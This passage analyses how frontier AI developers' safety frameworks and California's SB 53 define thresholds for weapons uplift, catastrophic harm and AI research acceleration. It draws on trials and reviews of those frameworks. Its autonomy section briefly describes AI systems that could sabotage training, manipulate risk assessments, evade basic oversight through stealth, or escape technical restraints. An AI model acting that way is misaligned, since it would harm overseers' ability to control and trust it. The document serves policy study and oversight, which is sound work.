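The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval, where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
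| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but other results favoured AI. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, although it uses much more of the data.

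The figure of 1.42 is the uplift on one task, whereas the companies' thresholds concern a whole weapon. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would be nearly 2.9 times as high. But Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, probably because the tasks were not independent and AI did not help equally with each. Multiplying the results of separate tests can therefore give a badly wrong figure for the whole project.

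The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial would miss any help AI gives with finding suppliers or setting up a laboratory. The models also date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those available in December 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is better evidence about how novices used the AI of that period than about any model a company is assessing now.

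### Two meanings of "significant"

Hong and colleagues found "no significant difference" on their main measure, but this does not show that the models failed to "significantly help" in Anthropic's sense, which is to give help large enough to matter. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it when the model had no effect. That depends heavily on how many people took part and how often they succeeded, not only on how much the model helped.

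The trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the upper end would mean that about 17% succeed with it. An assessor who counts a doubling as significant cannot rule that out from this result, but an assessor who uses Anthropic's cut-offs for Opus 4 could be more reassured, since even 2.62 is below 2.8. The conclusion therefore depends on the cut-off, and the current policy does not give one.

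The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected about 19% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure).

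Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no evidence of uplift, but the protocols were basic and the group without AI did surprisingly well. Anthropic concluded that the pilot provided little evidence either way. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution about negative results because statistical noise in a small trial can hide a real effect.

It would also be a mistake to assume that every statistically significant benefit is large enough to matter. Among the participants who attended regularly, AI's benefit for growing cells was statistically significant, with a ratio of 1.28. But growing cells is a routine skill, and an assessor might well decide that this much help with it is too small to matter. In a trial with 100,000 people in each group, even a rise from 50% to 51% would almost certainly be statistically significant.

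For a threshold, it is useful to compare the whole interval with a cut-off chosen before the trial. The trial supports a finding of significant help if the interval lies entirely above the cut-off, and a finding that the help was not significant if it lies entirely below. If the cut-off falls inside the interval, the trial hasn't settled the question, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime.

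Researchers have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, as Hong and colleagues note. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found that existing evaluations also differ in their baselines, scoring and decision rules, which makes their results hard to compare. They propose common criteria for deciding whether a model "materially increases" a non-expert's ability to plan an attack, compared with public tools alone. These criteria cover planning, so a model could meet them without making anyone more successful in a laboratory.

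## How large must the harm be?

After deciding how much help counts, an assessor still has to ask how much harm that help could lead to. A model that lets a novice poison a dozen people is dangerous, but few people would want it to trigger the same response as a model that lets a novice start a pandemic. Of the four developers, only OpenAI puts figures on the harm that its safety framework is meant to prevent. The others use words such as "catastrophic", "severe" and "significant". California's law also sets a numerical threshold, but it is far lower than OpenAI's.

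### How the four companies describe the harm

OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on other safety measures for many smaller harms. The same figures apply to both High and Critical capabilities. By OpenAI's general definitions, High capabilities increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones create a "qualitatively new threat vector". A capability that enables a new kind of attack that would kill 5,000 people could therefore be rated higher than one that increases the risk of a familiar kind that would kill 50,000.

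Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in "its plain meaning" and declines to adopt any statutory definition. Its examples, existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", are much worse than thousands of deaths. For novel weapons, a footnote adds a benchmark of events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions. The threshold for known weapons has no benchmark, although Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied "catastrophic harm" to events of a particular magnitude.

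An assessor could apply the COVID-19 marker to known weapons too, but that would exclude nearly every chemical weapon, since chemicals do not spread from person to person. Anthropic names chemical weapons in the known-weapons threshold, so it may intend a lower bar there, but this inference is weak because the novel-weapons threshold names them too. The known-weapons threshold also requires only "serious potential" for catastrophic damage. An assessor could read that phrase as including or excluding a weapon that would usually kill a dozen people but might kill 5,000 if everything went right for the attacker.

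Google's Critical Capability Levels cover "severe" harm, and its Tracked Capability Levels, introduced in April 2026, cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Google's glossary uses both terms to explain the levels but defines neither. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, while a model at a tracked level needs only a residual risk assessment. A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google for not explaining how the two kinds of harm differ in practice.

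Meta requires a catastrophic outcome to have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects. It then lists the outcomes it has in mind, without a casualty or dollar figure for any of them:

- In cybersecurity, the outcomes are cheaper or easier attacks, automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a large scale. Each must cause "large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss".
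- In chemistry and biology, they are the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to less skilled people, the spread of "high-impact" weapons to highly skilled people, and the development of biological weapons with novel capabilities.
- For loss of control, they are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment, or to monitor its behaviour in operation.

"Significant financial loss" sounds much easier to reach than "devastating". One of Meta's scenarios includes holding a single company to ransom, which could ruin the company without doing much harm to anyone else. Meta chose the loss-of-control outcomes because many routes to catastrophe pass through these failures, and it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. The outcomes are not harms in themselves, so an assessor can apply them without estimating how many people would die.

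Meta and OpenAI also restrict their frameworks to harms that people would feel immediately or could no longer prevent. A model that contributed to thousands of deaths over 30 years might fall outside both frameworks if people had time to correct the problem.

### California's figures and the companies' second definitions

California's SB 53 is much more exact. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two results:

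- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Either figure alone is enough, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, joins them with "and" in its summary. An earlier draft required more than 100 casualties, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. CSIS found that New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill later adopted the lower figure of 50.

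If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's for casualties and 200 times as high for money. The money thresholds also cover slightly different losses. OpenAI counts economic damage, which would include business lost during a pandemic, while the statute counts damage to or loss of property.

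A company can use both definitions because SB 53 defines the term only for its own purposes. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, but a voluntary policy does not have to use the same definition. Anthropic therefore has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. In a proposal for new AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53's, although it declines to use one in its own policy.

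OpenAI has made the same division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, filed under the California law and the EU's Code of Practice, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. It says the company's Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". The filing's figures don't mention serious injuries, which the California law counts, so an incident that blinded 60 people but killed nobody would meet California's figure but might not meet OpenAI's. However, OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", which leaves room for other harms.

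There is a good reason to have two definitions, since a regulator needs a line it can enforce, while a company may want its safety staff to concentrate on the worst outcomes. But OpenAI also copied its High threshold for biology into the filing, almost word for word, as "Tier 2". Neither version specifies how destructive a threat must be. An assessor who relied on each document's definition of harm to settle this could decide that a model capable of enabling a 200-death attack had reached Tier 2 but not High. OpenAI presumably intends the two levels to match, in which case at least one of the definitions has no effect on the threshold.

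Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance document, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes its absence. If Google uses its one framework for both purposes, that framework must cover the risk of an event that kills 51 people, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google would call such an event severe, significant or neither.

### "Additional expected harm at severe scale"

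Google's misuse thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so an assessor has to weigh the size of a harm by its probability. For a single type of attack that would kill h people, with a yearly probability of p₀ without generative AI (Google's baseline) and p₁ with the model:

Additional expected deaths per year = (p₁ − p₀) × h

The table applies this to two invented attacks.

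| Invented attack | Deaths if it happens | Yearly chance without generative AI | Yearly chance with the model | Additional expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 200 |
| Local poisoning | 20 | 10% | 60% | 10 |

The model raises the probability of the poisoning by 50 percentage points and that of the pandemic by only 0.02 points. Yet it adds 20 times as many expected deaths through the pandemic, because a pandemic would kill far more people.

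Whether 200 additional expected deaths a year would meet Google's threshold depends on what "at severe scale" describes. If it describes the event, the pandemic clearly qualifies, and any increase in its probability adds some expected harm at that scale. If it describes the expected deaths per year, 200 deaths would have to count as severe harm. That number is above California's figure but far below OpenAI's. To add 2,000 expected deaths a year, the model would have to raise the pandemic's probability from 1 to 21 in 10,000.

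The first reading is probably right, since Google elsewhere describes its critical levels as points where models may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Taken literally, however, that reading sets no minimum increase in risk. A model that raised the pandemic's yearly probability by one in a billion would qualify, although it would add only 0.001 expected deaths a year. Google surely does not intend that, so an assessor has to choose a minimum. On the second reading, the assessor would instead have to choose a period over which to count expected deaths, because 200 a year become 2,000 over ten years.

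The tracked level for weapons instead requires a "material risk" of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, and it does not mention expected harm. "Material" suggests that a very small probability is not enough. An added 2-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic might therefore count towards the critical level, while the same added chance of a smaller attack might not count towards the tracked level.

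### One incident under each definition

Suppose a few people with little training use a model's expert-level help to make a known chemical weapon. They release it in a city, killing 200 people and causing $5 billion in property damage. The definitions mostly concern risks rather than past events, so the question is whether each definition covers harm of this size.

| Definition | Is the harm large enough? | Reason |
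|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | The deaths are a tenth of 2,000 and the damage is a fortieth of $200 billion |
| OpenAI's legal filing | Yes | Both figures are above its limits |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not | The incident is far smaller than the policy's examples |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | It is probably at least "significant", but "severe" has no figure |
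| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Probably | It seems to fit the spread of "medium-impact" weapons to less skilled people |
| SB 53 | Yes | The deaths are four times the limit and the damage is five times the limit |

It is unclear how large the harm must be under Anthropic's framework, because the framework relies on the plain meaning of its terms. Most newspapers would call 200 deaths from a chemical attack a catastrophe, and an assessor who had not read the examples in the footnote might do the same.

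The model could still be High despite OpenAI's "no", because the High threshold has no minimum number of deaths. The answer would change to "yes" if the attack also gravely injured another 2,000 people, because OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths.

AGORA's text of SB 53 excludes a risk, however large the harm, if the model only repeated instructions that were already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The statute also counts casualties per incident, so ten separate attacks that killed 30 people each would not meet the casualty figure, even though they would cause 300 deaths in total. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no single-incident rule, and Meta's outcome for large-scale fraud depends on adding up losses across many victims.

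The law also treats cyberattacks differently from weapons. Suppose a criminal used a model to shut down several hospitals, causing the same 200 deaths and $5 billion of damage, but personally directed each step. The model would have acted with meaningful human oversight, so the incident would probably fall outside the statute's definition unless the model had also evaded someone's control. Meta's first cyber outcome could still cover it, because that outcome depends on the attack's cost, difficulty and consequences, not on whether a person was in charge.

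## When has AI research been automated or dramatically accelerated?

The thresholds for AI research concern models that do so much of the work of building their successors that new dangers could appear faster than people can find and fix them. These thresholds involve no attacker and no minimum number of deaths. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that faster AI research alone could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. To apply such a threshold, an assessor has to measure how fast AI is improving, estimate how fast it would improve if AI did none of the work, and decide how much of the difference to credit to AI. The rate without AI has to be estimated because nobody can observe it once researchers use AI every day.

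Anthropic has rewritten its threshold three times since March 2025. Four months after the last rewrite, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on models it expected to build.

### Four versions of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
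| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Higher level: roughly a 1,000-fold effective scaleup in a year |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI that could replace the whole research staff, or progress at double the rate expected without AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly |

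Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set its lower level at the ability to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The company's managers know that job well, so they can picture it more easily than they can picture a "novice" weapon-maker. The difficulty is in the word "fully". A model that handles 95% of a junior researcher's tasks but gets stuck on the rest has not fully automated the job, even though the company might then need one junior researcher where it used to need ten.

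Anthropic gave a calculation for the higher level, "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and that improvements made after training contributed a further factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year. Making two years of such progress in one year would be a 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 for improvements after training was an informal estimate, and replacing it with 2 would reduce two years of progress to about 550-fold.

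Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed both the reference to an entry-level researcher and the calculation. It kept a "working operationalization", under which a model crosses the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. An assessor could still use the 35-fold estimate from the older version, or choose another measure of progress and get a different answer.

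Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced two ways to cross the threshold. One is that the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, AI systems that could do the same work for $5 billion would count. Anthropic had changed its measure of automation from one junior researcher to its entire research staff. It notes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, but it has not added one.

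The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. In Version 3.1, the baseline was the rate the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research rather than more staff or computing power.

Under that comparison, a company could count as having doubled its rate of progress even if outsiders saw no acceleration, which Anthropic did not want. Suppose a company's fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was a 9-fold scaleup a year. New ideas then become harder to find, and progress would drop to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Since 9 = 3 × 3, the company fits two years of the progress expected without AI into one. Under Version 3.1, this would count as doubling the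 rate, although progress is only as fast as before.

Version 3.4 excludes this case by also requiring progress to be double the fastest rate that the company observed, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly. The company in the example would need an 81-fold scaleup. Anthropic argues that a steady trend could well stay steady if whatever is slowing research down continues to cancel out AI's help. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", whereas Version 3.4 requires that this seem likely.

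The change fits Anthropic's stated aim of catching the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI improves AI that then improves itself further, but it fits some of the recommended safeguards less well. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this threshold because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the results. Staff at the steady company would depend on AI just as heavily and have the same reason to distrust its work. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI systems covers part of this risk.

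Anthropic acknowledges in its list of changes that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Few of its other thresholds have changed as often, and none depends as heavily on estimating conditions that no longer exist.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress raises the effective scaleup in a year from the normal 9-fold to 81-fold. This is a doubling of the rate because the effective scale of the best model then doubles every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8.

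Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the speed of total progress, because their work mostly improves algorithms, while computing power grows with the budget for chips. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithms have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold in a year. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that requires algorithmic progress at three times its normal speed.

Even algorithmic progress depends on the supply of chips as well as the speed of researchers. Suppose a typical project takes ten weeks, five spent thinking and programming and five spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. AI tools that doubled the researchers' speed would cut the project to seven and a half weeks, so the lab would finish a third more projects in the same time. Tools that made the researchers infinitely fast would cut it to five weeks, which would only double the number of projects.

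This example is probably too pessimistic, because AI could also choose better experiments or make them cheaper to run. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so twice as many projects may bring less than twice the gain. In its footnote, Anthropic says only that doubling the inputs "does not necessarily double the rate of progress", which holds under any of these assumptions. A company whose staff say in a survey that they feel twice as productive has therefore learned fairly little about whether the threshold is near.

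### OpenAI's fivefold test and Google's missing number

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines one of its AI self-improvement levels by productivity and the other by progress. A model is High if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they could do in 2024. OpenAI does not define "highly performant" or "mid-career". A model could reach this level without speeding up progress much if a shortage of chips limited the work of the researchers and their assistants.

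OpenAI's Critical threshold is a model capable of "recursively self improving", for which OpenAI gives two indicators. What it calls the leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a new model generation in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's examples are the step from o1 to o3 for a generation and four weeks for the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks originally. The agent is the leading indicator because a company would usually have it before seeing the full effect on its schedule.

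Both indicators require judgment from the assessor. An agent might outperform the best scientists at designing experiments but be mediocre at deciding which problems matter, and OpenAI does not specify whether such an agent counts as superhuman. For the fivefold test, the assessor has to decide whether a new model improves on its predecessor as much as o3 improved on o1. OpenAI also equates Critical with "fully automated AI R&D", yet a company could meet the fivefold test while people still did part of the work.

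The length of "several months" matters because, at five times the normal speed, a lot of progress can accumulate while the company waits. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of this threshold, estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator triggers. That is consistent with a wait of about seven months (5 × 7 = 35 months of progress). If "several" means three, the figure falls to 15 months.

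The first level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the 2x example and the 2020-2024 reference period, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps that wording, and its glossary defines neither "substantially" nor "historical".

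Without a fixed reference period, the baseline can creep upwards, as it can when assessors measure uplift. A company that speeds up by 45% a year is about three times as fast after three years, but an assessor who compares each year with the one before will measure only a 45% speedup each time.

Another change Google made to the same sentence may matter as much as the missing number. It replaced "can or has been used" with "has been used", so a model no longer reaches this level merely by being able to accelerate research. Someone at Google has to use it first, and progress has to speed up as a result. An assessor therefore cannot find that a newly trained model has reached the level before the company puts it to work, although Google does set earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a level is approaching, which should reduce the delay. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, covers a doubling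 that the company expects as well as one it observes.

Google's other level, for automation, still uses "can". A model reaches it if, at roughly comparable cost, it can take over everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable. "Any team" most naturally means every team, but it could also mean at least one, in which case a model that could replace a single small team would qualify. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. AI systems that could replace all the researchers at four times the researchers' cost would meet Anthropic's test, but few people would call that cost comparable.

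### One laboratory under three frameworks

Suppose a lab took 20 weeks to produce a new model generation in 2024, when AI did little of its research. Its effective scaleup was then 9-fold a year, the fastest it had ever sustained. The lab now produces a generation three times as fast, in just under seven weeks, and has kept up this pace for six months. AI accounts for most of the gain, but the lab still needs its human researchers.

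| Threshold | Has the lab reached it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely | The rate is more than double the lab's earlier best, and AI plausibly explains it |
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly | A personal engineer for each researcher would probably not have tripled progress |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | A generation would have to take four weeks |
| Google 2.0, acceleration | Yes | Three times is above the example of "2x" |
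| Google 3.1, acceleration | Probably | Three times is substantial, if "historical" means 2024 or earlier |
| Google 3.1, automation | No | The lab still needs its researchers |

The frameworks differ more in their consequences than in their answers. Under OpenAI's framework, the lab would need strong security controls but could continue development, even at three or four times the 2024 speed indefinitely, without meeting the fivefold test. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google would require a safety case before the riskiest internal uses of the model and recommends strong protection against theft. Anthropic would carry out its own list of plans, including logging and analysing all critical AI development inside the company, and recommends that the industry defend such models even against attackers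 backed by leading states.

The cause of the speed-up matters under all three frameworks. A speed-up that came only from buying far more chips would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which excludes gains from extra computing power. Google's acceleration level and OpenAI's fivefold test also require that a model caused the improvement.

The answer would have been less certain under older versions of Anthropic's framework. At three times its earlier rate, the lab's annual scaleup would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729-fold, short of the 1,000-fold in Version 2.1. Under Version 3.0, if the assessor used the old estimate of 35-fold a year, 729-fold would equal about 1.85 years of 2018–2024 progress, just under the two years required. The 81-fold scaleup in Anthropic's current example would equal only 1.24 years.

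A company can "double" its progress under one version and fall well short of doubling it under the other, even though both use the phrase "two years in one". This does not prove that Anthropic lowered the threshold, because the 35-fold estimate included improvements made after training, which the newer example does not list separately, and Anthropic offers its two 3-fold figures as illustrations, not measurements.

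### Autonomy

The developers' early frameworks treated an AI system's ability to act on its own as a danger in itself. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly the ability of a model to copy itself, gather resources and keep itself running without people. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, so that reaching it prompted more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically raised the required safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

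By Version 2.1, the checkpoint had become the ability to perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. This is much easier to test than replication, because researchers can time people on the tasks and then give the same tasks to a model. Anthropic still didn't specify how often the model has to succeed, so a model might count as able to perform the eight-hour tasks whether it completes half of them or 95%.

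The current policy addresses autonomy in its threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that might act against their developers' intentions. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic does not define "moderate", but the capacity is enough if the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating how a company trains its next models.

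Whether a system crosses this threshold therefore depends partly on what it is used for, so an assessor cannot decide by testing the model alone. A model that answers customers' questions in an isolated chat window may be well below the threshold, but the same model would be above it if it wrote most of a developer's training code.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers this danger in more than 60 pages. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The threshold refers only to moderate capacity, so by this argument a model can cross it and still pose little risk. The report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

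In April 2025, OpenAI divided its "Model Autonomy" category into several parts. Self-improvement became a tracked category, with the High and Critical levels described above. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which have no levels, because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand these threats well enough. If OpenAI finds that a model can replicate autonomously, it plans to make replication a tracked category, so it would have to write the threshold after a model already had the ability.

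OpenAI describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. In response, it plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. It also warns that a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could escape the company's technical restraints, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

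OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cyber. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI accepted this substantial overhead for safeguards against autonomous behaviour, although its framework has no autonomy threshold that would have determined when to introduce them.

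Google DeepMind (2024) also began with a separate category for autonomy. Google dropped it in Version 2.0, arguing that its new section on deceptive AI covered most of the advanced risk. That section had two levels. A model reached the first when Google could no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, and the second when Google could not rule this out even with monitoring of the model's written reasoning. In Version 3.0, Google called both levels "illustrative only" and gave them no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

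Version 3.1 made the first level official, as the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, and left out the second. Google defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards.

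Because of the phrase "cannot rule out", whether the level applies depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. If Google's tests are poor, it may be unable to rule out much, and the level applies by default. This is cautious, provided that assessors are honest about how little a weak test proves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, says it is unclear which tests Google would use. "Enough", "basic" and "significantly" are also undefined, so two assessors with the same test results could disagree about whether any of these terms applies.

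### How the companies have applied the terms

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, when the entry-level researcher was still the relevant measure. It decided that the model had not reached that level, but called the determination more subjective than it would like. The policy's wording helps to explain why. Anthropic could rule out both AI research levels by showing that a model fell short of the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. Once a model could do such tasks, the company had to judge directly whether the model could do a junior colleague's whole job, and the policy named no test for that.

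METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report, the first after the July rewrite. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which a company can cross some time before the faster progress produces anything dangerous.

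On the same day, METR published its own investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

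An estimate of roughly two puts Anthropic almost exactly at its own threshold. If the normal rate is a 9-fold scaleup a year, as in Anthropic's example, progress 1.3 times as fast would give about 17-fold, twice as fast would give 81-fold, and three times as fast would give 729-fold. Anthropic would be far below the threshold at the low end of the range and comfortably past it at the high end.

The reference period, March 2024 to October 2025, adds another uncertainty because many programmers were already using AI then, whereas Anthropic's threshold compares today's progress with progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions". If AI had sped up research by 25% in that period, progress at twice the no-AI rate would be only 1.6 times the period's rate, and METR's figure would understate Anthropic's progress toward the threshold. The assessor would again have to decide whether a 25%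 speed-up was a "significant" contribution.

Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Even full access would not have produced a clear answer. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

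Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared the published findings with the wording of Version 3.4 and reached a more definite conclusion, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. This reading of the central estimate is reasonable, though a reader who gives more weight to the bottom of the range could disagree.

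Anthropic's own position changed within days. Early that month, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic then stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Zinner reports, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build.

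Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows this, since Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Google's current wording requires progress to have already sped up, so the same expectation would not be enough.

The two statements do, however, expose a gap in Anthropic's policy. Several of its rules apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the AI research threshold. One rule requires Anthropic to have an outsider review a heavily redacted Risk Report. In another, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. But "dramatic acceleration" describes the pace of a whole company, and no single model has to cause it. Anthropic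 could therefore have met the threshold in November without having any model that it considers highly capable. The promise to delay also covers imminent models, but the review requirement mentions only models that a report covers.

OpenAI made its first determination under the current framework in April 2025, when it found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in self-improvement or in either of the other tracked categories. Outsiders have had a smaller role in OpenAI's determinations than in Anthropic's. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the system card for GPT-5.5, a later model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluation.

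The boundary of Critical may soon matter a lot, because OpenAI is trying to build something very close to it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. An automated researcher that works as well as a good human one would not be "superhuman". If people remain in the loop, OpenAI could also argue that research is not "fully automated". But a company can run thousands of copies at once, day and night. Together, they might be far more productive than any human team, even if no single copy was better than a person. The framework does not specify whether OpenAI should judge one copy or all of them together.

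For most dangers, Google tests its models cautiously, because attackers may try harder than its testers to draw out a harmful ability. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge whether its models have reached the AI research levels partly by how much they are already speeding up its own work. This is sensible, since internal records of real projects are probably better evidence than an artificial test. However, they are also among the records a company is least willing to publish, as Anthropic's redactions show.

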